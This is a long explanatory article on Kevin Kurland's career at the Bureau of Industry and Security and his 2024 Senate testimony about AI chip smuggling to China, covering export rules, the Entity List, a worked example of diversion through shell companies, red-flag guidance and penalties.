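# Kevin Kurland on the smuggling and diversion of advanced AI chips to China

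## Kurland's role and the export controls he enforced

Kevin Kurland is a former American export control official who worked for 28 years at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS is the Commerce Department agency that licenses dual-use exports (goods and technologies with both civilian and military uses) and writes and enforces the US controls on them. Since October 2022 it has restricted the sale to China of AI chips, the processors that developers need to train and run large AI models. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of these chips, is not allowed to sell its best ones there, but some still reach China through front companies, false paperwork and third countries. Kurland ran the programme responsible for preventing this until 2025.

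Two of Kurland's posts are the most relevant to chip smuggling. He directed the Office of Enforcement Analysis from 2011 to 2021 and later became Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement, according to *Kevin Kurland*, a profile on the site of Beacon Global Strategies, the consultancy where he now works. The office's analysts at BIS screen licence applications, pick the foreign buyers that officers will visit and nominate companies for blacklisting. The later job was the senior career post in enforcement, and Kurland stayed when the Assistant Secretary above him, a political appointee, left with the president.

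Beacon's announcement of Kurland's hiring dates the start of his enforcement job to 2020, while his official BIS biography, *Kevin J. Kurland*, places him at the analysis office until 2021. A leadership list from BIS (2020) probably explains the overlap, since it lists him twice, as deputy chief of staff for policy and as acting Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement.

He also knew the agency's licensing side. He was acting chief of staff there from 2009 to 2011, and he sat on a White House task force on export control reform from 2009 to 2017. In *Spotlight on Commerce*, Kurland described the task force's plan as one control list, one licensing agency, one computer system and one main agency to coordinate enforcement.

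By March 2025 Kurland had returned to the licensing and policy side of BIS. The *Preliminary Agenda* (2025) of a BIS conference lists him as performing the duties of Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, and John Sonderman as performing those of the Assistant Secretary for enforcement. On January 13, 2026, Beacon Global Strategies (2026) announced that Kurland had joined the firm as a senior adviser in its new export control practice. He is also a non-resident expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. According to the CSIS page *Kevin Kurland*, his last two government posts were the two most senior career positions at BIS.

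Each of Kurland's jobs limited what he could say. At the April 2024 hearing where he gave his fullest account of the subject, a senator asked what he would change if he were king for a day. "I cannot respond to policy prescriptions. I am on the enforcement side," he answered, according to the U.S. Senate transcript *Improving Export Controls Enforcement* (2024). So his silence that day on whether the controls were too loose or too tight is not evidence of his opinion. In 2025 he did work on policy, but as an acting official in an administration that was dropping its predecessor's main chip rule, so he was poorly placed to criticise either administration.

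As a consultant, Kurland is free to discuss policy, and he has done so, for instance in *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland 2026), a piece for CSIS. But he now has clients, and in the announcement by Beacon Global Strategies he said business leaders need advisers who can help them anticipate new rules and "inform policy decisions before they happen". The firm named no clients in the announcement. Nothing suggests that the work has changed his views, but an outsider cannot tell whether a given recommendation would help or hurt a company that pays his firm.

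### Licensing and enforcement at BIS

BIS separates licensing from enforcement. Export Administration writes the rules and processes companies' applications to ship controlled goods. Four departments (Commerce, State, Defense and Energy) review each application along with intelligence reports. Export Enforcement handles goods shipped without permission or in breach of a licence's terms. When Senator Rick Scott complained that the government had refused only 7 percent of licence applications for China in 2022 and approved 3,249, Kurland told the Senate panel that licensing was not his responsibility.

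Although enforcement and licensing are separate, enforcement analysts pass damaging information about a buyer to the licensing officers. Kurland thought this mattered. He said that in most partner countries the two groups work apart, so the enforcers do not know what the government has licensed and the licensing staff do not know what is leaving the country.

Kurland had a small staff of about 200 agents and analysts to cover every kind of dual-use good, from aircraft parts to firearms. In his written testimony, *Statement of Kevin J. Kurland*, Kurland (2024) lists their broad powers: agents can inspect dual-use goods anywhere in the United States, detain shipments, order back goods that have already left, issue subpoenas and make arrests.

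Detention works best at an American port, but foreign factories make the vast majority of chips, as Kurland told the senators. A chip can go from a plant in Taiwan to a server factory elsewhere in Asia and then to a customer without entering the United States. US law still applies to it, because the foreign direct product rule extends BIS controls to certain foreign-made goods that depend on American technology or tools. But with no American agents at the port, BIS has to rely on paperwork, foreign governments and its own visits.

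In these visits, called end-use checks, a US official confirms that the item is at the foreign address and that the buyer is using it as the exporter said. BIS did more than 1,500 checks in over 60 countries in 2023, its highest number to date. Kurland wrote that most targeted Russian and Iranian evasion as well as exports to China, but he gave no figure for chips. In April 2024 BIS had eleven export control officers abroad, in Beijing, Hong Kong, Taipei, Singapore, Dubai and four other cities.

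A check also needs the host government's consent, and China had allowed none for more than two years before October 2022. BIS then gave governments 60 days to permit a check. If a government does not, BIS may put the buyer on its Unverified List, which removes some licence exemptions and adds record-keeping duties. After another 60 days, it may move the buyer to the Entity List. China began to cooperate, and BIS completed over 130 checks there in the following year and a half.

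The Entity List is the stronger sanction. Nobody may send specified items to the foreign parties on it without a licence, which BIS usually refuses. Kurland's analysts produced the overwhelming majority of nominations, and by April 2024 the list held nearly 800 Chinese parties. Because the list identifies parties by name, a listed buyer can evade it by having an associate set up a shell company, a firm with little or no real business that hides who is buying. The shell's name will pass a seller's screening software until BIS connects it to the listed buyer.

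BIS can impose an administrative fine on its own against companies that break the rules, up to about $365,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction. If the violation was wilful, it builds a criminal case with the Justice Department, and the maximum penalty is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. BIS can also bar a company from exporting.

The agency imposed the largest stand-alone fine in its history under Kurland. Seagate, an American maker of hard disk drives, paid $300 million in 2023 for shipping millions of drives without a licence to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, after its two main competitors had stopped. The record still stood after he left the job. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) ranks the roughly $252 million that Applied Materials, a maker of chip manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay in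 February 2026 as the second highest. Both are large companies with American assets to lose, so a fine matters much more to them than to a shell company in Hong Kong.

### The chip controls from 2022 to 2026

BIS issued the first broad controls on AI chips on October 7, 2022. Nvidia kept supplying Chinese customers with slightly slower chips that the rules still allowed. BIS said these offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" (quoted in CSIS 2025). In October 2023 BIS rewrote the rules to cover a much larger set of chips. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* attributes the 2022 version's problems to technical blind spots, lawful sales of chips just under the thresholds, and smuggling. Better drafting can fix the first two but does little about smuggling, and a wider ban increases the range of chips that can be smuggled.

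In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule. It sorted countries into three tiers, with nearly free trade in chips for the first and a presumption of denial for the third, which included China. Companies had until May 15 to comply. On May 13 BIS, now under the Trump administration, announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write another. The rule remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. The older controls on China stayed in force throughout, and Miller & Chevalier note that BIS had to remind exporters of this in May 2026.

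By then BIS had relaxed its policy on some chips. Until January 2026 it presumed that it would refuse any licence to send an advanced AI chip to China. Since January 15 it has decided case by case for chips below set limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth, roughly those at the level of Nvidia's H200, which is a generation behind the best. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) sets out the conditions:

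- An exporter's shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test the chips before each shipment.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, including those who would use the chips over the internet.

The relief covers only direct exports from the United States. BIS still presumes it will deny licenses for chips shipped to China from a third country, and for chips sold to a buyer outside China, such as in Singapore, that has a Chinese parent company.

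The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), another Washington think tank, calculated that the cap would let China buy almost 900,000 H200-class chips, and judged the safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable". The change will probably both help and hinder enforcement. A Chinese company that can buy an H200 lawfully has less reason to smuggle one. But as the law firm Morrison Foerster argues in *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, more licensed trade means more licence conditions to monitor, and the best chips are still forbidden.

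BIS changed the rules again on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, limited remote access to chips in foreign data centres, and began to require licences for AI chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion.

### Where a seller loses sight of a chip

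Diversion means moving a controlled item to a user or country for which its export was not authorised. It can happen without the chipmaker noticing. In 2024, a company could send AI chips to Malaysia without a licence if the buyer had no Chinese parent company and the seller had no reason to think the chips would be sent on elsewhere.

A chip designer in California has a factory in Taiwan make 512 AI chips and sells them to a server builder. At this point the designer knows where every chip is. The builder mounts the chips eight to a server and sells the 64 servers to a distributor in Singapore. The designer has a contract with the builder but not with the distributor, and it learns about later customers only what the builder passes on.

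The distributor has found a customer, a five-month-old data-centre company in Kuala Lumpur. The customer sends a registration certificate, a signed promise not to re-export and a delivery address, but it is a shell company. The server builder has now lost track of the chips too, because it has only a name on a form. Only the distributor deals with the customer, so only it is in a position to notice the red flags, the signs that should make a seller inquire further before shipping. The money comes from a Hong Kong firm that appears nowhere in the order, and the delivery address belongs to a freight forwarder, a business that arranges transport for other people's goods. The distributor also earns its margin only if the sale goes through.

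At the forwarder's warehouse, workers peel the labels off the servers, describe them as adapters on new customs forms, and send them to Hong Kong and then to Shenzhen. The distributor has now lost sight of them too. Sending goods through a third country on the way to their real destination is called transshipment. It is ordinary and legal for most cargo, but here it was used to divert the servers. The example resembles criminal cases that the Justice Department announced between August and December 2025, in which Morrison Foerster describes false labels, forwarders listed as the final customer, and payments from unnamed companies.

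BIS had few chances to stop this shipment. The servers never passed through an American port, so agents could not detain them, and the buyer was too new to be on the Entity List. An officer from the Singapore post could have driven up to check the address, but in the first week he would have found 64 servers in their crates and reported no problems. By the third week he would have found an empty room, which would have helped an investigation and the next Entity List nomination, but the chips would already have been in China.

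Liability depends largely on knowledge. Export rules count "an awareness of a high probability" as knowledge, as Morgan Lewis points out, so a distributor that disregarded the Hong Kong payment could not plead ignorance. The designer and the server builder probably could, because they never saw the payment.

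## What Kurland told the Senate about AI chips and China

On April 10, 2024, Kurland testified under oath to the Senate's Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Spending Oversight, alongside Eun Young Choi of the Justice Department and James Mancuso of Homeland Security Investigations, which also investigates illegal exports. The hearing lasted about an hour and a half and covered China, Russian drones, Iranian procurement and TikTok. AI chips came up in only a few of Kurland's answers, and most of those concerned four Chinese companies that BIS had blacklisted that morning.

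### How China gets restricted technology

Senator Maggie Hassan, who chaired the subcommittee, asked all three witnesses what new tactics China, Russia and Iran were using to avoid US enforcement. Kurland answered that these countries have the intent and the resources to acquire advanced technology "through any means necessary", according to the U.S. Senate transcript. He listed lawful purchase, cyber theft, other theft, shell companies and transshipment as methods, and said that "maybe in the case of China" the resources were "almost unlimited".

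Kurland's list covered AI, biotechnology, advanced computing and quantum technology together, so not every method on it is a way to smuggle chips. Hackers, for example, can copy a chip's design or an AI model's code, but not the physical chip. Shell companies and transshipment matter most for hardware, and smugglers usually combine them. Kurland also included lawful purchases. An unlisted Chinese company that bought one of the slower chips Nvidia designed to fit the 2022 rules broke no law, so his agents could do nothing about it.

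Kurland's one example was a theft case that did not involve chips. A month earlier, prosecutors had indicted Linwei Ding, a Google employee whom Kurland described as "stealing AI software and technology to take it back to China". The theft was still only an allegation. Kurland was more careful in his written statement, which said that, according to the indictment, Ding moved trade secrets from Google's network to a personal account while secretly affiliated with Chinese AI companies.

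Kurland spent most of the rest of his answer on the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which BIS and the Justice Department started in February 2023 to bring agents and prosecutors together on such cases. When Mancuso also began to describe the government's response, Hassan stopped him and said she had been asking how the three countries evade enforcement.

Kurland did not trace any shipment of AI chips from seller to final user during the hearing, or name a distributor or forwarder that had handled one. He came closest near the end, when he said BIS had officers in the United Arab Emirates and in "key transshipment countries like Hong Kong and Taiwan" to prevent "those types of diversions". He also told Senator Rick Scott that BIS gets leads on Chinese evasion from some of the suspicious activity reports that banks file with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. A bank might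 well report a Hong Kong firm's payment for servers if the firm has no obvious connection to the buyer.

### Four companies and three descriptions

BIS had announced 11 additions to the Entity List that morning, six of them Chinese. Two of the six had helped Russian or Iranian drone programmes. Kurland brought up the other four on three occasions, and he described what they had done differently each time:

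- He told Scott that they were "involved with providing AI chips to China's military modernization programs".
- He told Senator Mitt Romney that they "were explicitly diverting AI chips to the Chinese military weapons program".
- Hassan had understood him to mean that all six companies were providing AI technology to China. He told her that four were "seeking to acquire AI chips" for military modernisation and for "military intelligence end users".

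These are quite different accusations. A company seeking chips may not have any yet, in which case the controls may be working, while one that provides chips to the military has delivered them. Diversion is worse still from BIS's point of view, because it means someone has broken the export rules.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave its formal reasons for adding the four companies to the Entity List in *Addition of Entities to and Revision of Entry on the Entity List* (2024), a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal of rules. The companies are LINKZOL (Beijing) Technology, Xi'an Like Innovative Information Technology, Beijing Anwise Technology and SITONHOLY (Tianjin). BIS wrote that all four were "acquiring and attempting to acquire U.S.-origin items" to help China modernise its armed forces. It connected only LINKZOL and Xi'an Like to military-intelligence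 users, so Kurland's answer to Hassan was too broad on that point.

Of his three descriptions, "seeking to acquire" is the closest to the notice. The notice's own word, "acquiring", is slightly stronger because it implies that the companies had obtained some American goods. "Providing" is a reasonable inference, because goods acquired to support the military presumably go to the military. Nothing in the notice supports "explicitly diverting", since BIS did not accuse the four companies of breaking licence terms or sending goods somewhere they were not supposed to go.

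BIS did not need to make that accusation to list the companies. It needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a company is involved in activities contrary to US security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. A prosecutor would have to prove far more. A committee of officials from several departments decides by majority vote whether to list a company. The consequences are still serious, because the licence requirement for these four companies covers everything subject to US export rules.

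The notice also does not mention AI chips. Neither does the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Adds 11 Entities to the Entity List* (2024), which quotes three officials senior to Kurland but not Kurland himself. So the public explanation that these companies were after AI chips comes from his testimony. In the Reuters report *Chinese firms helping military get AI chips added to US export blacklist*, Freifeld and Chiacu (2024) attributed the explanation to him and noted that the government's posting "did not detail the reason". They also merged his answers to Scott and Hassan into one sentence, so readers could not tell that he had given more than one version. Reuters could not reach the companies. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused the United States of abusing the list to "contain and suppress" Chinese firms.

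Kurland was probably speaking loosely. He was answering live questions, and he was imprecise about other things that afternoon. He told Scott that the Entity List had "over 800" Chinese companies, while his written statement gave the figure as "nearly 800". He had access to intelligence and may well have known that the goods were AI chips, but his testimony is poor evidence that AI chips had reached a Chinese weapons programme.

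Hassan asked Kurland how egregious the violations were and what else the government should do about the companies. He replied that China's efforts were a daily concern and that countering them took significant resources and analysts overseas. She said she wanted "a sense of what these entities are doing" and that perhaps the subcommittee would learn more the next day. The notice published in the Federal Register the next day did not include that detail.

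The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* has since reported that Sitonholy, one of the four, won a bid in 2022 to supply data-processing accelerators to a unit of the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force in Guangdong province. The contract was worth about $117,000, enough for perhaps a dozen high-end chips. Sitonholy was then an "elite partner" of Nvidia, a title for firms with a proven ability to deploy its products. The records do not show whether Sitonholy delivered the accelerators, and Nvidia told The Wire China that it had not done business with the company for several years.

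This fits "seeking to acquire" well. It also suggests that at least one of the four was very unlike a typical smuggler, since an official Nvidia partner inside China didn't need a shell company in Malaysia, at least until BIS restricted the best chips in October 2022.

### Whether limiting the supply of chips can work

Romney asked the panel how much was getting past the controls, mentioning large chips in particular, and whether the controls were a sieve or it was "drip, drip, drip". Mancuso replied that legitimate trade far outweighs illicit trade. That is no doubt true of trade in general, but Romney had asked about the most sensitive goods. Kurland did not offer a figure.

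Romney then told Kurland that he thought it was very difficult to control AI software, some of which developers had already released openly. He said some people therefore believe that the only way to prevent the worst uses of AI is to limit the supply of the chips it needs. He asked whether the United States could do that successfully, or whether the answer was "no, we really cannot."

Kurland gave a long reply but did not say yes or no. He described the controls BIS had placed on particular companies and on China as a whole. He called the matter "a complex problem set" and gave two reasons it was hard: offshore chipmaking, and the split between licensing and enforcement offices in partner countries. He said the "biggest vulnerability" was goods that should go through the licensing system but do not. Refusing license applications does not stop smugglers, because they do not apply. Kurland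 said BIS was using "all the tools at our disposal".

It would have been strange for the head of an enforcement programme to tell senators that it could not work. But he could not have justified a yes without some idea of how many chips were getting through, and he gave no estimate at any point in the hearing. If BIS had one, classified or otherwise, he did not mention it. The numbers he did give were for BIS's own activity, such as end-use checks, denial orders and Entity List additions. Those can go up because enforcement has improved or because there is more smuggling to find, so they do not help much with Romney's question. (Outside researchers later tried to estimate the number of smuggled chips.)

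Romney's question is also ambiguous. If he was asking whether BIS can stop nearly every illegal shipment, the answer is surely no. But he could have been asking whether the controls can keep China's computing power well below what it would otherwise be, and they might do that even if some chips are smuggled in. Suppose Chinese companies would buy a million of the best chips a year without the controls, but can only smuggle in 100,000 with them. That would be a terrible enforcement record, but the controls would still have reduced the supply by 90 percent.

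Kurland did not separate these two meanings. He came closest to addressing the wider meaning a few minutes later, when he told Senator James Lankford that BIS's actions against Chinese chipmakers and equipment manufacturers "do retard and delay their capabilities". This was a stronger claim about results than anything he had said to Romney, but he gave no evidence for it and did not say how long the delay was.

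### Huawei and the purpose of the Entity List

Lankford asked whether the government was succeeding in limiting Huawei. Kurland said the company had been on the Entity List since 2019. "But they are still getting bigger," Lankford said. Kurland replied that the list "is not necessarily aimed at preventing their growth". He said its purpose was to prevent Huawei from misusing American technology, and that he had "a level of confidence" that the listing and the foreign direct product rule had made a significant difference in doing so.

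He cited the Seagate penalty and another case from about 2021 as evidence of how aggressively BIS pursued violations. Seagate is an awkward example because Huawei had already received the drives while it was on the list, though the penalty may well have frightened other suppliers.

Lankford accepted that a Chinese company would keep growing and said his real concern was the next Huawei. He asked whether the government knew which company that would be, and called the listing process "whack-a-mole." Kurland did not name a company, but said that BIS worked with the intelligence agencies daily and would review "the next champion" if it identified one.

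On Kurland's account of the Entity List, enforcement has not failed if Huawei doubles in size using only Chinese technology. The same reasoning would apply if China's AI industry caught up using Chinese chips. This is a sensible position for an enforcement official, since his agents can only act on goods that US law covers. But it is much more modest than Romney's aim of limiting the worst uses of AI by limiting the chips. It is also hard to reconcile with Kurland's own remark about delaying Chinese capabilities. He may have seen the delay as a welcome side effect of denying China American technology, but he did not explain.

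### The threat he described

Kurland's reasons for keeping the technology from China were mostly military. He said he shared Scott's concern about China's illicit procurement for "destabilizing military modernization programs and mass surveillance programs". In his written statement, he also listed weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses among the uses that most concerned his staff.

In the strongest passage of the statement, which is about the Strike Force, Kurland wrote that technologies like AI, quantum computing and hypersonics "may eventually be powerful enough to deliver military overmatch" and could change the world's balance of power. Overmatch is a military term for an advantage so large that the other side cannot fight effectively. Kurland did not argue that AI chips had already given China such an advantage.

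Kurland also gave no example of a weapon or surveillance system that ran on smuggled AI chips. His written statement describes 17 enforcement actions, including cases about aircraft parts, missile components, hard drives and guns for a Haitian gang. None is about a shipment of AI chips, and the phrase "AI chips" does not appear in the statement. BIS had restricted these chips only 18 months earlier, though, and criminal investigations take a long time.

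The AI risk that Kurland described is deliberate misuse by a rival state, whose government uses a properly working AI system to strengthen its army or watch its own people. He did not discuss accidents, loss of human control over AI systems, or harmful uses of AI by the United States and its allies. He said, citing the US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment, that misuse of AI could lead to transnational threats, but he did not specify them. This focus is unsurprising from an export enforcement official, whose job is to keep goods away from particular users.

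Kurland's reasons concerned China's army and security services, but the rules he was enforcing were broader. Since October 2022 the controls on AI chips have applied to all of China, including companies that want to build chatbots. Kurland's reasons justify the wider ban only if chips in civilian data centres can end up being used for military work. He did not make that argument at the hearing, but there is now some evidence for it.

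WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) summarises a study of more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. In one record, the military's logistics force awarded Paratera, a commercial computing company, a contract worth about $2.8 million for time on its processors. Under such a contract, the chips stay in a civilian data centre and the military sends its work to them, so customs officers have no shipment to stop.

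The study also supports Kurland's claim that the Chinese military was seeking these chips. WireScreen found over 540 records that named specific accelerators, most often Nvidia's A100, which the United States had banned from China in 2022. In January 2024, one Cyberspace Force unit asked for servers that had chips of that class and could run password-cracking software.

It is much less certain that the military received the chips. WireScreen's title describes the military as "acquiring" them, but The Wire China, reporting on the same study, noted that the records do not indicate whether export-controlled items reached the military. Some tenders failed and some suppliers ran short, which is consistent with Kurland's claim about delay.

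Nvidia rejects the premise, and a spokesperson told The Wire China that China has "more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications". But Nvidia wants to sell chips in China, so it has a reason to play down their military value. Military units also kept asking for Nvidia's chips by name, which they would have had little reason to do if Chinese chips were good enough for every military purpose.

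### The postponed January hearing

Kurland was originally scheduled to testify on January 23, 2024. The U.S. Senate witness list for that day has the same title and three witnesses as the later hearing. The subcommittee postponed the hearing because Romney was "under the weather", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). Kurland's written testimony came out anyway, so there are two versions, eleven weeks apart.

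Kurland's January and April statements are nearly the same. The January statement already included the passage about military overmatch. For April he added the reference to transnational threats and six more enforcement actions, including the Ding case and the arrest of Ilya Kahn, whom prosecutors accused of sending hundreds of thousands of semiconductors to a sanctioned Russian business. The number of Strike Force locations rose from 14 to 17. In a closing list of technologies, he changed "semiconductors" to "advanced semiconductors".

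In January, Kurland wrote that BIS had completed over 130 end-use checks in China "in the year since" its October 2022 policy on delayed checks. In April he gave the same number for the whole period since the policy began, though it probably should have been higher by then. Either BIS had done very few checks in the meantime or, more likely, nobody had updated the count.

Kurland discussed AI chips that day only in the questions and answers, since neither written statement mentions them. Much of what he said was about companies that BIS had listed that morning. If Romney had been well in January, the hearing would have taken place before those listings, and Kurland might have said very little about AI chips.

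Nobody mentioned Nvidia at the April hearing. The chipmakers that senators named were Intel, AMD, Texas Instruments and Analog Devices, mainly because Senator Richard Blumenthal was asking about the more ordinary chips in Russian weapons. Kurland did not mention remote access, the renting of chips over the internet, in his spoken testimony or in either written statement. He may have addressed these subjects later in his written answers to senators' follow-up questions, which are in an appendix to the printed hearing record but not in the web version.

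## What he asked of chipmakers, distributors and Congress

Kurland wanted companies to catch most diversion themselves. His written statement described industry and universities as "the first line of defense" in an export control system. With so few staff, he had little choice, and a seller usually deals with a buyer long before BIS hears of that buyer. He asked companies to screen their buyers, stop supplying those BIS warned them about, find out who ends up with their goods, investigate red flags and report their own violations. He asked Congress for staff and computers.

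Almost none of Kurland's requests to chipmakers, distributors and Congress were about AI chips in particular. He made his most specific requests when Senator Blumenthal questioned him about ordinary American chips in Russian weapons. Some of those requests suit AI servers much better than others do.

### Screening buyers

Senator Lankford asked how companies keep up with constant changes to the Entity List. Kurland said BIS and the customs service start looking for newly illegal shipments the day after a listing, according to the U.S. Senate transcript. Companies can download the Consolidated Screening List, a free file that combines the blacklists of the Commerce, State and Treasury departments. The government updates it in real time, and a company's software can check each buyer's name against it before a sale. Kurland recommended it especially to small and medium-sized firms that cannot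 afford commercial screening software.

Screening customers by name is cheap and worth doing, but it only catches names that are on a list. In July 2025 Cadence, an American maker of chip design software, agreed to pay BIS $95 million over sales to China's National University of Defense Technology, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). The university was on the Entity List, but Cadence's account was in the name of "Central South CAD Center", so a name search would have found nothing. A visitor could have discovered that the equipment was on the university's campus and that the two organisations shared staff. But employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary already knew who the customer was, and screening does not help when the seller's own staff take part in the deception.

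### The exchange with Blumenthal

Blumenthal was leading a separate Senate investigation into how American chips reached Russia. He said exports by four large US chipmakers to five countries near Russia had jumped after 2021, and that those to Kazakhstan had risen by more than 1,000 percent. He asked whether the manufacturers must have known something was wrong.

Kurland said that the supply chain was complex but that "industry needs to do more". Over the previous few months, he had signed more than 40 letters to major distributors, manufacturers and express carriers. He wanted companies to voluntarily stop selling to the buyers on the lists that BIS sent them. He also wanted them to build better relationships with distributors so that they could "track who the actual end user" was.

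Blumenthal praised Kurland's dedication but questioned his method, saying, "Talk is cheap." He asked whether the government had anything stronger than "jawboning" but easier to use than criminal prosecution, which requires proof of intent. Kurland said that BIS had been tightening its controls but that this was the other side of the bureau's work, and he returned to discussing guidance and lists.

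According to NYU's Compliance & Enforcement blog, Matthew Axelrod, the Assistant Secretary above Kurland, announced in March 2024 that BIS had sent such letters to more than 20 American companies. Each letter listed over 600 foreign parties that were still selling dual-use goods to Russia, and BIS asked the companies to stop shipping to them. A sample letter was dated February 7, 2024, so Kurland's 40 letters were probably part of the same campaign.

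Kurland could have told Blumenthal that, although the request in such a letter is voluntary, the letter makes it much harder for a company to plead ignorance later. BIS stressed the "high probability" standard for knowledge in guidance on the letters in July 2024, three months after the hearing. In August it applied the standard in a $5.8 million settlement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Export Controls ‘Loopholes’ Are a Risky Path for Trade Compliance*. So the letters can have a real effect, provided BIS checks what the recipients do next and punishes some of those who keep shipping.

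### From Russian weapons to AI servers

Many of the chips in Russian drones cost a few dollars each, and distributors sell them by the million. A server with eight of the best AI chips costs roughly $300,000. The 64 servers in the earlier example of a diverted shipment would have cost about $20 million.

This makes Kurland's request to trace the final user far more practical for AI chips than for five-dollar components, which nobody can follow to their last owner. A distributor with a $20 million order can afford to send someone to the data centre to record the serial numbers, and to send that person back six months later. It can also ask about electricity, because the 64 servers would draw around 650 kilowatts before cooling. A buyer with no contract for that much power is not planning to run them at that address.

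The request to stop selling to named parties is less suited to AI servers than to the cheap chips that traders sell to Russia. BIS drew its 600 names from data on Russian imports. Smugglers of AI servers put false descriptions on customs forms, so there is no comparable record to search. They can also use a new shell company for each order, because one order is worth millions. A trader that supplies Russia with cheap chips has to make many sales, so its name stays useful to BIS for longer.

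Kurland did not explain how companies should change their distributor "relationships". The obvious way is by contract. A chipmaker could refuse to supply any distributor that will not name its customers, and reserve the right to inspect the servers after delivery. But a specialist quoted by Kharon, a company that sells risk data, said exporters could only until recently require Chinese distributors to disclose their customers' full names. He said such transparency had become "a real tough question" since Beijing told Chinese businesses to ignore certain US sanctions.

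That matters more for the chips that BIS now licenses for China than for smuggling through Singapore or Malaysia, where the distributor is not a Chinese business. The bigger problem there is that a dishonest distributor will sign the contract and supply a false name, so the chipmaker still has to check.

### Red flags and the May 2025 guidance

Blumenthal also asked what the red flags were. Kurland gave the example of a company that did not exist before Russia invaded Ukraine and was now receiving sensitive goods. He did not give an equivalent example for AI chips.

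He does not seem to have given one in public later either. Axelrod gave the enforcement speech at the 2024 BIS Update conference, published as *Remarks as Prepared for Delivery* (2024). The *Preliminary Agenda* for 2025 lists Kurland as a panellist but does not quote him. Apart from his CSIS piece on remote access, no remarks by him on AI chips have been found from these conferences, other industry events, the trade press or his time at Beacon.

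BIS itself published red flags for AI chips on May 13, 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Kurland was then on the policy side of the agency, but nothing identifies him as an author of the guidance. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* lists several of the warning signs:

- The customer never bought advanced computing chips before October 2022.
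- The customer is vague about its location or its ultimate parent company, especially if it may be in China or Macau.
- The recipient has no apparent need for chips of this kind.
- A party to the sale has an address similar to one on a government blacklist.

The first of these closely resembles Kurland's example. A buyer that appears only after the controls begin may exist to get round them. The sign is weaker for AI chips because the AI boom started at almost the same time as the controls, so plenty of honest data-centre companies bought their first AI chips in 2023 or later. The other three take more work from the seller but are more informative. A check like the address one could have exposed the account at Cadence.

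The guidance also covers more of the supply chain than Kurland did. BIS warned about the use of American chips to train or run Chinese AI models, which can happen without anyone moving a chip. Foreign companies that help train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence risk being added to the Entity List even if they haven't broken any export rules, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

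Kurland wanted banks' reports of suspicious payments but did not ask lenders to vet the chip purchases they finance. After the guidance came out, Tamer Soliman, a trade lawyer at Mayer Brown, told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that financial firms had a "real need to get up to speed on export controls".

### Penalties and self-disclosure

Romney asked what would happen to corporations that had been shipping AI chips into China. Kurland listed the maximum prison term and fines, and said BIS hoped large penalties would persuade other companies to set up compliance programmes and report any violations they found. Such voluntary self-disclosures to BIS can reduce a company's penalty. Kurland said BIS would act aggressively against companies that knowingly broke the rules and kept quiet. He also thought it unfair for a company that pays for compliance to lose business to one that does not.

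His main example was Seagate, which he brought up four times in an hour and a half. Seagate became Huawei's only supplier of hard drives after its competitors stopped supplying Huawei. It was fined $300 million and received a suspended five-year denial order, which lets BIS cut off its exports if it breaks key terms of the settlement. A company that sells around the world may fear that more than the fine. According to the law firm Hughes Hubbard, Axelrod called the case a "down payment" on future enforcement.

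The maximum administrative fine is high enough to deter an ordinary business. Suppose a distributor earns 10 percent on the $20 million server order, or $2 million. BIS could fine it twice the value of the sale, $40 million, so the distributor would lose money on average if the chance of paying that fine were above 5 percent. But BIS has to find the sale first, and a shell company with an empty bank account can ignore the fine. Deterrence works best on distributors, server builders and other firms with something to lose.

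Settlements announced by BIS in 2026 suggest how much disclosure can reduce a penalty. Bosch, the German engineering company, reported that it had sent Huawei about $72 million of sensors and software without a licence, and BIS set the penalty at half that amount. Applied Materials illegally shipped about $126 million of chipmaking equipment and agreed to pay twice its value, the legal maximum. BIS's announcement of that settlement mentioned no self-disclosure. Relative to the value of the goods, Applied Materials' penalty was four times Bosch's, though some of the difference may reflect the type of goods, since Bosch's sensors go into phones and cars.

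None of these cases involved AI chips, and Kurland did not name any company that BIS had penalised for selling them. The Seagate case is also an imperfect model for smuggling. Seagate's rivals had announced that they would stop supplying Huawei, so it was not hard to tell who was still selling it drives.

### Tracking chips after the sale

Near the end of the hearing, Romney suggested making some of this compulsory. For a few highly sensitive goods, a company that shipped outside the coalition of 39 countries with controls on Russia would have to know where each item was. It would also have to report how much it had sent and to whom, put people in the country to check, and pay heavy fines if it failed. Neither Singapore nor Malaysia belongs to that coalition, so the rule could have covered the whole route in the earlier example.

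Eun Young Choi of the Justice Department deferred to Kurland on the idea of new burdens on companies. Kurland said he could not comment on policy and promised only that BIS would aggressively enforce any new measures. Romney's idea was in effect a mandatory version of what Kurland had just asked companies to do with their distributors, but that does not mean Kurland supported it.

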